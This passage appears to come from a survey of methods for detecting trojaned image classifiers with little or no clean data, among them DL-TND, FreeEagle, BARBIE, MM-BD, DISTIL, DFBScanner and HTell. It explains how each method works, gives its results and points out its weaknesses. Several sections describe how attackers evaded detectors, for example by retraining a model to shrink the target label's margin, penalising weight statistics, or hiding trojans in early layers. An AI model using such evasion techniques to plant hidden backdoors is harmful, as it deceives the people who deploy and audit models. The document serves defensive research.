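Wang and colleagues tested DL-TND on 85 trojaned and 85 clean models, which used three architectures and three datasets. The triggers on CIFAR-10 photographs and GTSRB traffic signs were small dots, crosses and triangles. Some models had two trojans, with a dot for one target label and a cross for the other. The third dataset was a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the triggers were watermarks. DL-TND used five images per class for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and two per class for GTSRB.

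The table gives the number of models that each method classified correctly.

| Dataset | Models | DL-TND, T₁ = 0.7 | DL-TND, outlier test | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 trojaned | 39 | 33 | 26 |
| | 40 clean | 40 | 32 | 22 |
| GTSRB | 30 trojaned | 29 | 30 | 18 |
| | 30 clean | 30 | 23 | 21 |
| ImageNet, nine classes | 15 trojaned | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| | 15 clean | 14 | 12 | 11 |
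| Total | 85 trojaned | 82 | 74 | 48 |
| | 85 clean | 84 | 67 | 54 |

With the fixed threshold, DL-TND had a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 56% and 36% for Neural Cleanse. The gap in detections was widest for the watermarks, where Neural Cleanse found four of 15 trojans. That fits the argument that a rule based on trigger size works poorly for large triggers, although 15 models are too few to measure the difference precisely.

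The version of DL-TND with the outlier test allows a fairer comparison with Neural Cleanse, because both methods then use the same test and neither needs a tuned threshold. DL-TND still found 74 trojans to Neural Cleanse's 48, but its false positive rate rose to 21%. Much of its near-perfect result therefore came from the choice of threshold. Wang and colleagues do not describe choosing that threshold, 0.7, on a separate set of models. They report that values of T₁ from 0.54 to 0.896 give a detection rate above 76.5% for trojaned models and above 82% for clean ones, so DL-TND could misclassify many models if the threshold were poorly chosen within that range.

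The AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was at least 0.99 over all 170 models for each of the three percentiles. DL-TND also identified the right target label in nearly all cases, with AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99. The main results used more than one image per class, but on CIFAR-10 models the AUC was 0.96 with only one, 0.98 with two and 1 with five.

If the test models were a random sample of the models a user might scan, 82 detections out of 85 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90% to 99% for the true positive rate. One false alarm in 85 would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 6%.

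But the test models were far more alike than a random sample would be. The attackers had poisoned 10–12% of the training data, and every trojan worked on at least 98.6% of inputs. The triggers came from a few simple designs, and no model had more than 43 classes. The results show that DL-TND can detect strong universal trojans of this kind, but not whether it can detect label-specific trojans or works against attackers who try to hide the shortcut.

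Other researchers got conflicting results, even on simple triggers. Shen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.86 for DL-TND on TrojAI's first round. Zheng and colleagues tested a data-limited detector from the same paper, which they label "DFTND", and list AUCs of 0.45 and 0.51 on two groups of first-round models, no better than guessing. They chose its threshold using 200 models, but AUC does not depend on the threshold. Differences in the search settings or the code might explain the gap.

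### Results without images

The main test of DF-TND used 1,000 seeds on ten trojaned and ten clean models trained on CIFAR-10 or the nine-class ImageNet set. The AUC was 0.99 whether the seeds were random noise or clean images.

Ten trojaned and ten clean models make 100 pairs, so an AUC of 0.99 would mean that the detector ranked one pair wrongly. This is strong evidence that the detector can separate the two groups in that experiment, but ten models of each kind are a weak basis for estimating error rates. Even a detector that flags 26% of clean models would pass all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Later tests on more varied models gave much worse results. For example, Yu and colleagues found a true positive rate of 22% on 1,200 trojaned models.

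Wang and colleagues also tested DF-TND on clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels. The AUC was 0.92 on 20 trojaned and 20 clean models, equivalent to ranking 32 of the 400 trojaned-clean pairs in the wrong order. They report no similar test for DL-TND, which they list as suitable only for attacks with a trigger. They also do not explain why maximising neuron responses should reveal a trojan planted without a stamped trigger, so it is hard to predict which other clean-label attacks DF-TND would detect.

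Another experiment used a smaller share of trojaned models, five of 55. Both detectors kept an average AUC of 0.99. Wang and colleagues also measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged models are really trojaned as the threshold changes. It was 0.97 for DL-TND and 0.96 for DF-TND. Trojaned models still made up 9% of the collection, so these results are weak evidence of how the detectors would perform at a site where perhaps one model in 1,000 is trojaned.

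### Weaker trojans

Wang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training data to produce trojans with different attack success rates. The detectors were less reliable when the success rate was lower.

| Poisoned data | Average attack success rate | DL-TND's AUC | DF-TND's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.7% | 65% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.70 |

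The shortcut hypothesis probably explains this. A trigger that works on only 30% of images no longer sends every image to the target label. DL-TND's universal search then has to find another way to change the labels of the remaining images, and DF-TND has a weaker response to amplify.

DL-TND held up better at the lowest success rate, perhaps because its real images still provided useful information. The paper does not say how many models it used for each row, so the gap between 0.82 and 0.70 may be partly due to chance.

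A trojan that works 30% of the time could still be useful to an attacker who can try again with different images. If the attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). An attacker could therefore accept a less reliable trojan in exchange for a better chance of passing the scan.

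## How do later detectors replace the missing images?

Wang and colleagues' data-free detector starts from random noise instead of real images. Other detectors use images recovered from the suspect model, probe images prepared in advance, artificial activations in the middle of the network, or images from a generator. Most of these detectors still need something besides the suspect model, usually a set of reference models.

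### Recovered pictures and probe images

A trained classifier keeps some information about what its classes look like. *DeepInspect* (Chen et al., 2019) uses this information to build a substitute dataset through a process called model inversion. It picks a label and adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until the model assigns that label with high confidence. It repeats this to produce a set of labelled images for every class.

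The scanner then trains a generator, a second network that takes random numbers and a target label and produces a change to add to a picture. Training favours changes that make the suspect model assign the target label to the recovered pictures, and penalises large changes. One generator covers every label, so the scanner does not run a separate search for each. Finally, the scanner compares the sizes of the changes and flags a label that needs an unusually small change.

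DeepInspect doesn't need reference models because it compares the suspect model's labels with one another. It also doesn't need a pretrained generator because it trains a new one for each suspect model. But like Neural Cleanse, it assumes that the trigger is small. It also depends on the quality of the recovered images, because a change that makes the model label a poor imitation of a cat as a plane may have no effect on a photograph of a cat.

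Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, did most of the computation before the scan. They trained many clean and trojaned reference models, ran the same few probe images through each one, and gave the resulting logits to a small classifier that estimated whether the model was trojaned. They optimized the classifier and the pixels of the probe images together, so that the images separated clean models from trojaned ones well. Scanning a new model takes almost no time, because the user only has to run the probe images through it and give the logits to the classifier.

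The drawback is that it needs reference models that match the suspect model's task and contain trojans similar to the attacker's. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) tested MNTD, another detector that trains a classifier on reference models. MNTD detected 83% of trojans with a simple patch trigger, but no more than 10% of those with a trigger that altered a single pixel. It also flagged 27% of clean models. Preparing it took 32 hours and a large supply of clean images, which a user without data would not have.

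### Artificial activity in the middle of the network

FreeEagle, the detector by Fu and colleagues, cuts the network in two at a middle layer. The first part, the feature extractor, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an internal representation. The second, the classifier part, turns that list into class probabilities. FreeEagle discards the feature extractor and searches for internal representations to feed into the classifier part, instead of recreating pictures.

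The method relies on a side effect of trojan training. For the trigger to work, the classifier part must prioritise the trigger's features over those of the victim class. Fu and colleagues argue that this also slightly raises the target label's probability on ordinary victim-class inputs, perhaps to 0.01 where other wrong labels get 0.00001. K-arm optimisation's pre-screening uses the same effect in real images. But real images vary in how clearly they show their class, so such a small difference is hard to measure reliably. An artificial representation can be a cleaner example of the class than most photographs.

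For each class c, FreeEagle starts from random numbers and looks for the representation r that minimises

L(h(r), c) + 0.005‖r‖₂

Here h is the classifier part and L is the cross-entropy loss. The second term keeps the numbers in r from growing very large. If the layer before the cut never produces negative numbers, the search replaces any negative values in r with 0. FreeEagle runs the search twice for each class and averages the results to get a "dummy" representation.

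FreeEagle then feeds each dummy through the classifier part and records the probabilities in a grid, with one row for each dummy and one column for each label. The diagonal holds each dummy's probability for its own class, so FreeEagle sets it to 0. The remaining values show how strongly each class tends to be mistaken for every other class. A target label's column should have unusually high values.

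This design greatly reduces the computation needed to search for label-specific trojans. A 43-class model has 1,806 ordered pairs of victim and target classes, but FreeEagle fills in the grid with 86 searches, two per class. Each search also uses only part of the network. On a single graphics processor, a scan took 81 seconds for a ten-class model and about 18 minutes for a 43-class one. Label-specific trojans are still harder to detect than universal ones, partly because a single victim class raises only one entry in the target label's column.

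If the cut is too close to the input, the first half of the network may not yet have turned the trigger into a few distinct features, but if it is too close to the output, an attacker can hide the trojan in the first half by making pictures with the trigger produce the same representation as ordinary pictures of the target class. Fu and colleagues recommend cutting near the middle of a network with up to 30 layers, and around the tenth layer of a larger one. When they hid trojans in the first ten layers of traffic-sign models and also made the cut there, FreeEagle detected only 44% of them. However, those trojans had an attack success rate of only about 5%, so they were of little use to an attacker.

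### FreeEagle's score and its correction

FreeEagle averages each column and compares the highest average with the rest:

score = (max − Q₃) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles, the values below which a quarter and three-quarters of the averages lie. The score measures how far the highest column average is above the others, relative to their typical spread.

Fu and colleagues report scores for three models trained on CIFAR-10. A clean model scored 0.96. A model with a patch trojan that turned birds into frogs scored 3.68, as the method predicts. But a model with a trojan that turned dogs into ships scored only 0.40, less than the clean model.

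Similar classes explain the low score. In the clean model, the dummy for "dog" gave "cat" a fairly high probability, so the "cat" column already stood out. A weak trojan can raise a second column to about the same level, so neither stands out from the other and the score falls. The following invented example shows both effects for ten classes, using the third-lowest and third-highest averages as the quartiles. The trojan raises one column from 4 to 15 in the second model and from 4 to 7 in the third.

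| Model | Column averages, in thousandths | Q₁ | Q₃ | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Strong trojan | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 15 | 3 | 6 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Weak trojan | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction treats unusually low scores as suspicious too:

corrected score = |score − C|

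C is the typical score of a clean model, which Fu and colleagues set to 1.0 for colour pictures and 1.5 for greyscale ones. With C = 1.0, the corrected scores of their three real models are 0.04 for the clean one and 2.68 and 0.60 for the trojaned ones, so both trojaned models now rank above the clean one.

The correction makes FreeEagle more dependent on reference models, since C has to come from models known to be clean. The threshold also needs reference models. Fu and colleagues used 30% of their clean and trojaned models to choose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the clean ones, then scanned the rest. Across all their attacks and datasets, FreeEagle detected 65% of the trojans, with a false positive rate of 4%.

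The score is also less reliable for models with few classes, because quartiles are not very informative with only a few columns. For two-class models, Fu and colleagues suggest using the difference between the highest and lowest averages instead, but they left this for future work.

### Competition between two classes

FreeEagle tests one representation at a time. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, mix two and measure which one controls the output. Suppose a and b are internal representations of classes A and B. The mixture

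(1 − β)a + βb

is all A when β is 0 and all B when β is 1. The relative competition score is the smallest β at which the network's answer changes from A to B. A score of 0.65 means that A keeps control until B makes up 65% of the mixture, while a score of 0.2 means that A gives way easily.

In a first experiment with real images, trojans raised some of these scores and lowered others. With a universal trojan, representations of the target label were hard to displace, with an average score of 0.65. With a label-specific trojan, the victim class was unusually easy to displace, at 0.32. With an input-specific trojan, whose trigger features work for only one picture, the average for the target label was only 0.17. A detector that flagged only high scores would have missed the label-specific and input-specific trojans.

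Instead of using images, BARBIE creates two artificial representations for each class. Like FreeEagle's dummies, the first makes the network assign that class. The second must also push the network away from every other class. Zhang, Bai and colleagues expect this to bring out the trigger's features, which are mixed with the target label's ordinary features in the first representation. BARBIE then makes the second representation for one class compete with the first for another, and repeats this for every ordered pair of classes.

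The detector measures individual scores, the averages for each class, and the overall spread and shape of the scores. It learns the normal range of each measurement from clean reference models, widens the ranges to reduce false alarms, and flags models whose measurements fall outside them. It needs no trojaned reference models and no pretrained generator. The main tests used about 60 clean reference models for each dataset.

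Those tests covered more than 10,000 models. The next table gives the range of results across four datasets, each with its own network architecture.

| Trojan | True positive rate |
|---|---|
| Universal | 91–100% |
| Label-specific | 84–100% |
| Input-specific | 99.9–100% |
| Clean-label | 97–100% |

BARBIE's false positive rate was between 0.3% and 3.7%, depending on the dataset. Without the widened ranges, it flagged 16–22% of clean models. When 5% or 10% of its reference models were secretly trojaned, it still detected at least 77% of the trojans with patch, blended, filter and composite triggers, and its false positive rate stayed below 8%.

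These results may depend on careful tuning. One setting controls how strongly the second representation avoids other classes. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased the average detection rate on CIFAR-10 models from 41% to 97%. Zhang, Bai and colleagues used 0.5 for their main tests, but 0 for vision transformers (a newer type of image network) and 0.001 for networks first trained on unlabelled pictures. A user with only clean reference models could check for false alarms but could not tell which value would detect the most trojans.

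### The largest possible lead

Wang, Xiang and colleagues' detector, MM-BD, needs no images, reference models or pretrained generator. For each class c, it searches for the input that gives c the largest possible lead over its closest rival:

r_c = max over x of [ g_c(x) − max g_k(x) over k ≠ c ]

Here g_c(x) is the logit for class c on input x. The method is named after this "maximum margin". The scanner starts from random pixel values and repeatedly adjusts them to increase the margin, keeping them in the valid brightness range. It does this from 30 random starting points for each class and keeps the largest margin it finds.

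The input does not have to look like a trigger or anything else. Unlike Neural Cleanse, MM-BD requires no assumption about how the attacker adds the trigger.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect the target label to have the largest lead because the network can learn the trigger thoroughly, since a trigger looks much the same in every poisoned picture while real birds or trucks vary a lot. The trigger has to raise the target label's logit and lower the others enough to outweigh the rest of the picture.

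A simple linear model shows the reasoning. Suppose the trained model classifies every training picture correctly with a lead of at least τ. For a clean picture x from victim class s, and for the same picture with trigger v added and target label t,

g_s(x) − g_t(x) ≥ τ

g_t(x + v) − g_s(x + v) ≥ τ

In a linear model, g(x + v) = g(x) + g(v), so adding the two lines cancels x and leaves

g_t(v) − g_s(v) ≥ 2τ

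The trigger must cancel the victim class's lead and then give the target class an equal lead. If the network scores "cat" 5 points above "plane" for a picture of a cat, the trigger has to change that difference by 10 points.

The argument gives some reason to expect the target label to stand out, but it is not a proof. Real networks are not linear, and the result only sets a minimum for the target label's lead. A clean class could have an even larger lead for some input that does not resemble a training picture, so experiments are needed to check whether the target label stands out.

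### Testing whether one class is an outlier

MM-BD now has one number per class and must decide whether the largest is too large to be chance. It sets that number aside and fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the rest. Let H(r) be the share of the fitted curve that lies below r. With K classes, the p-value is

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1)

MM-BD reports a trojan if p is below 0.05 and names the class with the largest lead as the target label.

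The exponent accounts for the number of classes, because the largest lead tends to be larger by chance when there are more classes. Suppose a ten-class model's largest lead is higher than 98% of the fitted curve. That would be unusual for a class picked at random, but p = 1 − 0.98⁹ = 0.17, so the scanner passes the model as clean. If the lead is higher than 99.9% of the curve, p is 0.009 and the scanner flags the model. The threshold for ten classes is 99.4%.

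In theory, the test should flag 5% of clean models, but it flagged 11% of clean CIFAR-10 models. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute this to estimating the curve from only nine numbers. Leaving out the largest number probably contributes too. In a clean model that number is a normal part of the distribution, so leaving it out makes the curve too narrow and the largest lead look more unusual than it is. A stricter limit on p reduces false alarms but also misses more trojans.

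| Limit on p | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91% | 11% |
| 0.02 | 88% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 85% | 7% |
| 0.005 | 82% | 0% |

Choosing the best limit would require reference models, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues kept it at 0.05 for their main results.

### MM-BD's results

The largest test used ten groups of 30 trojaned CIFAR-10 models. A detection counted only if MM-BD also identified the right target label.

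| Trigger | One victim class | All other classes as victims |
|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard over the whole picture | 87% | 90% |
| Change to one pixel | 83% | 100% |
| Small patterned patch | 90% | 100% |
| Single-colour patch | 77% | 100% |
| Blended patch of noise | 87% | 100% |

MM-BD's detection rate varied little with the type of trigger. Neural Cleanse found at least 93% of the trojans with patterned patches but no more than 37% of those with blended ones, and it wrongly flagged 43% of clean models. MM-BD took 27 seconds per model, while Neural Cleanse took 308. MM-BD had more trouble detecting trojans with one victim class, but it found 85% of them on average without having to search pairs of classes.

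Results on three other datasets were similar. MM-BD detected between 73% and 100% of the trojans in each group and made no false alarms on the two datasets with 100 or more classes, where it has more numbers to fit the curve to. It wrongly flagged 10% of clean traffic-sign models, perhaps because some signs are much more common than others in that dataset. A class with far more training pictures than the rest can develop an unusually large lead even without an attack.

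Weak trojans were again harder to find. Against a clean-label attack, MM-BD detected one model out of ten when the attack's success rate was 11%, six at 65%, eight at 88% and all ten at 94%. It also detected eight of ten models with input-specific triggers and all ten with a trigger that slightly warps the picture. The groups are small, but the results support the claim that the method does not depend on a fixed trigger pattern.

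The test cannot work if every class is a target label, because it has no normal classes to compare with. In ten such models, the leads were clearly larger than in clean models, so a user with clean reference models could still have detected the trojans.

An attacker who controls training can also manipulate the lead directly. Wang, Xiang and colleagues retrained a trojaned model to reduce the target label's largest lead while increasing those of the other classes. The p-value rose to 0.34, so MM-BD classified the model as clean, although the trigger still worked on 96% of test images. The main drawback for the attacker was that one pass through the training data took almost 11 hours, compared with 35 minutes for the whole of normal training.

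Natural features can cause errors too, since a class whose pictures all share one distinctive feature may also have a large lead. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes an addition that steers a detector's search away from the ordinary features of the class being tested. The addition works with many kinds of detector but requires a small set of clean images.

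### A picture generator as a guide

A search that can change every pixel freely often produces a pattern that looks like static and fools clean models as well as trojaned ones. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. It uses a version of OpenAI's GLIDE trained on about 64 million pictures.

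For each pair of source and target classes, DISTIL starts the generator from noise and runs it for 50 steps. At each step, it calculates which change to the picture would most increase

log [ f(target | x) / f(source | x) ]

where f is the suspect model's probability for each class, and shifts the picture in that direction. The generator meanwhile keeps pulling the picture towards shapes and textures that occur in real photographs. DISTIL also adds some random noise at each step, which tends to destroy fragile patterns that depend on exact pixel values. If the finished picture does not receive the target label with high confidence, it tries again, up to five times.

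DISTIL adds the resulting candidate trigger to real images from the source class and measures how far the target label's probability rises above that of the source class. The model's score is the highest value over all source-target pairs. The title calls the method "data-free", but only the trigger search is data-free. The final score uses held-out clean images, so DISTIL as a whole is a data-limited detector.

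DISTIL's accuracy averaged 88.5% on BackdoorBench, a public collection of trojaned models with 11 types of attack, and 81% on six rounds of TrojAI. The next table compares DISTIL with k-arm optimisation, using figures from Mirzaei and colleagues and scanning times from *DISTIL*'s supplement.

| TrojAI round | DISTIL | DISTIL with clean images in the search | K-arm optimisation | Hours per model for DISTIL |
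|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (trial round) | 83% | 85% | 91% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 83% | 84% | 90% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 80% | 82% | 76% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 78% | 82% | 82% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 85% | 86% | 79% | 2.1 |
| 11 | 80% | 84% | 62% | 14.4 |

K-arm optimisation averaged 80%, about a percentage point less than DISTIL. It did better than DISTIL in three of the six rounds but much worse in round 11, where models had up to 130 classes and four triggers. The main paper calls DISTIL's figures accuracy, while the supplement gives the same numbers as AUCs, so small differences between methods may not be meaningful.

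DISTIL's scanning time grows with the number of class pairs. A faster version tries only one source class for each target, the one whose average features in the network differ most from the target's. It cut scanning time for round 11 from 14.4 hours to 0.2. Its accuracy was two to six percentage points lower than the full version's in every round, although Mirzaei and colleagues describe it as equally effective.

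DISTIL's generator did the most to make up for the missing images. When Mirzaei and colleagues removed it and searched the pixels directly, average accuracy fell to 66%, even though that version used clean images in its search. Adding clean images to the full method raised accuracy by only two points, to 84%. Reference models mattered more than clean images. DISTIL's settings came from TrojAI's training models, and replacing them with fixed settings lowered average accuracy from 81% to 76%.

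## Can the weights alone reveal a trojan?

A trojan often leaves a trace in the final layer of an image classifier, and a scanner can check for this trace in milliseconds by computing statistics on the weights and biases. Deciding which statistics are abnormal is harder, and usually requires comparing the model with others of the same kind.

### How poisoning changes the final layer

The final layer receives a list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers compute from the picture x. For each class i, it stores a bias bᵢ and a list wᵢ with one weight per feature. The logit of class i is

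zᵢ = wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ

Here f(x) is the list of features, and the dot means multiplying each weight by its feature and adding up the results. For a trojan to work, the target label t must beat every other class j by some margin Δ on a picture x′ that carries the trigger:

(w_t · f(x′) + b_t) − (w_j · f(x′) + b_j) > Δ

Training reaches this margin in many small steps. If p_t is the probability that the network gives the target label for a poisoned picture, the slopes of the cross-entropy loss L are

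∂L/∂w_t = (p_t − 1) f(x′)

∂L/∂b_t = p_t − 1

Early in training, p_t is far below 1, so p_t − 1 is negative. Training moves against the slope, so it adds a multiple of the picture's features to the target's weights and raises the target's bias. Suppose the features are 2, 0 and 1, p_t is 0.1 and the step size is 0.1. The three weights then rise by 0.18, 0 and 0.09, and the bias rises by 0.09.

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) starts from the same side effect of poisoning as k-arm optimisation's pre-screening, which is that a poisoned picture keeps most of its original features. During training, ordinary pictures of cats raise the "cat" weights, and pictures of everything else lower them. If a universal trojan has "plane" as its target, poisoned pictures of cats, ships and deer all raise the "plane" weights, as pictures of planes do. Many image classifiers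 also pass their features through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, so none of these updates can lower a "plane" weight. Fields and colleagues therefore expect the target label to have an unusually high average weight.

The effect is only a tendency, because clean pictures of cats and ships still lower the "plane" weights. It should be weaker for a label-specific trojan, because the relabelled pictures come from only a few classes and the cover samples push the target's weights back down.

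The network can also reach the margin without a high average weight. If the trigger changes the features by δ, then f(x′) = f(x) + δ, and the inequality becomes

[(w_t − w_j) · f(x) + b_t − b_j] + (w_t − w_j) · δ > Δ

When j is the picture's true class, the part in square brackets is negative, because the network classifies the clean picture correctly. If that part is −5 and Δ is 1, the trigger must contribute more than 6. Training can achieve this by enlarging the target's weights, or by aligning them with δ while keeping their average the same. It can also raise the target's bias, which reduces how much the trigger must contribute but brings clean pictures closer to being misclassified. Finally, the earlier layers can make δ larger while the final layer stays the same, which an informed attacker can use to hide the trojan.

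### Looking for a high average weight

Fields and colleagues calculate the average weight of each class and measure how far the highest is from the rest:

Q = (highest − second highest) / (highest − lowest)

This is Dixon's Q test, a statistical test for a single outlier in a small sample. Suppose the highest average in an eight-class model is 4, the second highest is −2 and the lowest is −6 (all in thousandths). Then Q is the gap between the top two, 6, divided by the full range, 10, which gives 0.6. Published tables give a cut-off of 0.468 for eight values at 90% confidence, so the test flags the model without any reference models.

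On TrojAI models with polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the trojans and flagged 3.8% of the clean models. A threshold of 0.492 flagged 1% of the clean models but missed 8% of the trojans. Fields and colleagues picked these thresholds after seeing the results for the same models.

Filter triggers were harder to detect. The paper's text reports that the test missed 2% of them at a 9% false positive rate, but its table gives 16% missed at that rate and about 20% at a 4% rate. The headline result, 98% detection with a false positive rate under 4%, therefore applies only to polygon triggers.

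The test can fail even when the trojan has the expected effect. In one model that estimated people's ages, the attack raised the target's average weight and lowered all the others. But the target's average had started unusually low, so it still did not stand out. Comparing the model with the original clean one would have revealed the change.

An attacker can also train the model with a penalty on the gap between the target's average and the overall average. When Fields and colleagues tried this on traffic-sign models, the target no longer stood out. Accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.3%. But the penalty left a different trace by shifting many of the target's weights to the same small negative value.

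How useful the average weight is depends heavily on the network's architecture. Yu and colleagues tested it on models that had learned the same ten classes of photographs, using eight different patch triggers. It identified all 32 trojaned models with the GoogleNet architecture and none of the 32 with PreactResNet-18. In one model with a blended trigger, they found that the target class had an ordinary average weight but the largest bias of any class.

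### DFBScanner's 62 indicators

Yu and colleagues designed DFBScanner to combine many such signs. It starts with 12 basic indicators, each of which gives one number per class.

| What the indicators describe | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Distribution of the weights | Average, absolute value of the average, variance, standard deviation |
| Overall size of the weights | Average absolute weight, length of the weight list (the square root of the sum of squares), share of the total "energy" |
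| Bias | Bias alone, bias plus the sum of the weights, bias plus the average weight after rescaling both |
| Relation to other classes | Average difference in direction from the other classes' weights, a "certainty" score based on the sum of the weights |

DFBScanner uses each indicator in five versions. One is the number itself, and the other four measure in different ways how far a class lies from the rest, for example in standard deviations. That makes 60 indicators, and two more combine the average weight with the bias. The indicators overlap a good deal, so they are not all independent pieces of evidence. For instance, the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

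Yu and colleagues next ran four standard feature-selection methods on reference models and kept the smallest set of indicators that performed best. They did this once for all models together, once for each dataset, and once for each combination of dataset and architecture. The set for all models contained 55 of the 62 indicators, while the set for TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, contained 22. Selection mainly saves time, since the detection rate with all 62 indicators was only about one percentage point lower than with the most specialised sets.

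To scan a model, DFBScanner scales the selected indicators from 0 to 1 and averages them to get one score per class. These scores form the model's profile, which DFBScanner compares with the average profile of clean reference models. It uses cosine similarity, as Wang and colleagues' data-limited detector does for neuron responses. If the similarity is below a threshold λ, DFBScanner reports a trojan and names the class with the highest score as the target label.

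Here is an invented example with five classes and one indicator, the average weight (in thousandths).

| | A | B | C | D | E | Similarity to clean profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average clean profile | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Model 1, average weight | 2 | −4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | |
| Model 1, scaled | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.92 |
| Model 2, average weight | −2 | −4 | 0 | 16 | −2 | |
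| Model 2, scaled | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.62 |

With λ set to 0.8, model 1 passes and model 2 fails, and DFBScanner flags class D. Dixon's test would also separate the two models, since Q is 0.3 for model 1 and 0.8 for model 2. The profile is more useful when a clean model has an uneven pattern, perhaps because some classes have more training images than others. It can also reveal an attack that targets every class, where no single class stands out.

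### What "data-free" leaves out

Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 trojaned reference models to choose DFBScanner's indicators, build its clean profile and set λ. These models had the same architectures and the same four training datasets as the models in the main test.

The clean profile is the most restrictive of these requirements. Cosine similarity compares the profiles class by class, so the reference models need the same classes in the same order as the suspect model. A hospital that downloads a classifier for 37 skin conditions would need clean models for the same 37 conditions, and training them would require medical images.

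The reference set does not have to include every attack, so a user doesn't have to guess exactly which trigger the attacker chose. When Yu and colleagues left out a random half of the attack types for each combination of architecture and dataset, the detection rate fell by no more than two percentage points on any dataset. However, this test still used reference models with matching architectures and classes.

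Yu and colleagues also tested DFBScanner without a reference clean profile or a preset λ, as a user might run it on a batch of downloaded models that includes a few trojaned ones. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they mixed one to three trojaned models with 11 to 25 clean ones. They compared each model's profile with the others and flagged models whose average similarity was unusually low.

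| Trojaned models per combination | Trojans found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 18 | 1 of 382 |
| 2 | 35 of 36 | 1 of 382 |
| 3 | 51 of 54 | 0 of 382 |

These results are much closer to real data-free detection, because nobody has to know in advance which models are clean. However, the other models in the batch now serve as the references, so the method needs a batch of models for the same task, most of them clean. Someone with a single unusual model has no such batch. Yu and colleagues also do not state whether they used reference models to choose the indicators for this test.

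### Feeding random numbers into the last layers

A scanner can also test how the last layers behave instead of measuring their weights. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes HTell, a detector from some of the same researchers as DFBScanner. HTell skips the layers that process the picture and feeds random numbers, in place of features, into the "head", the one or more layers that turn features into logits. Yu, Yin and colleagues expect a trojan to enlarge the range of features that the head assigns to the target label, so a trojaned head should assign random features to that label unusually often.

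For each class, HTell averages the model's output probability over all the random lists. In a ten-class model, perfectly balanced responses would give every class an average of 0.1. If one class averages 0.6 and the threshold is 0.3, HTell flags the model and identifies that class.

When the head is a single layer, simple algebra shows how this relates to the weights. If every random feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, its average is ½, so the average logit of class i is

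½ × (sum of the weights in wᵢ) + bᵢ

HTell then responds to much the same thing as Fields and colleagues' test, plus the bias. With 512 features, raising a class's average weight by only 0.01 raises its average logit by 2.56, which multiplies its odds against another class by about 13 (e^2.56 ≈ 13).

For architectures that produce both negative and positive features, HTell draws random numbers from a bell curve centred on 0. The average logit then doesn't depend on the weights, but larger weights make the logit vary more from one random list to the next, so a class with large weights wins by a wide margin on some lists. HTell chooses between the two kinds of random numbers by first running 32 noise images through the whole model and checking the range of the features.

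The choice has a large effect. On PreactResNet-18 models, HTell detected 98% of trojans with the bell curve but only 57% with numbers between 0 and 1. On ResNet-18 models, it detected 81% with the bell curve and 99% with numbers between 0 and 1. The average weight missed every trojan in the PreactResNet-18 models. This may be partly because Fields and colleagues' argument assumes that features are never negative, while Yu, Yin and colleagues class PreactResNet-18 among the architectures with normalised or signed features.

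HTell needs no images, but Yu, Yin and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 trojaned reference models to choose the random numbers, the statistic and the threshold for each architecture. With those settings, HTell detected 99% of 4,850 trojaned models and flagged 2% of 426 clean ones. A scan took about 13 milliseconds.

They also tested HTell without a threshold, by ranking collections of 100 clean models and 10 to 100 trojaned ones. Average precision, which is 100% if every trojaned model ranks above every clean one, was between 91% and 100% for photograph classifiers and at least 99.5% for traffic-sign classifiers. A model-sharing site could use such a ranking to decide which models to investigate first, but not how many to investigate.

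### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An organisation that updates its own model can compare the new version with an old one it trusts, unlike someone who downloads a stranger's model. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents a method called MIST that uses this comparison. MIST measures responses to images rather than analysing weights, and the defender needs a trusted earlier version, the original clean training set and clean test images.

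MIST first measures how much a model normally changes during an update. It splits the clean training set into halves, trains a model on one half and continues training it on the other. Before and after the second stage, it runs the clean test images through the model and makes a histogram (a "spectrum") of neuron outputs in a late layer for each predicted class. The distance between a class's two spectra measures how much the model's response for that class changed. Pasini and colleagues repeated this 15 times with different splits, which gave 15 examples of a harmless update.

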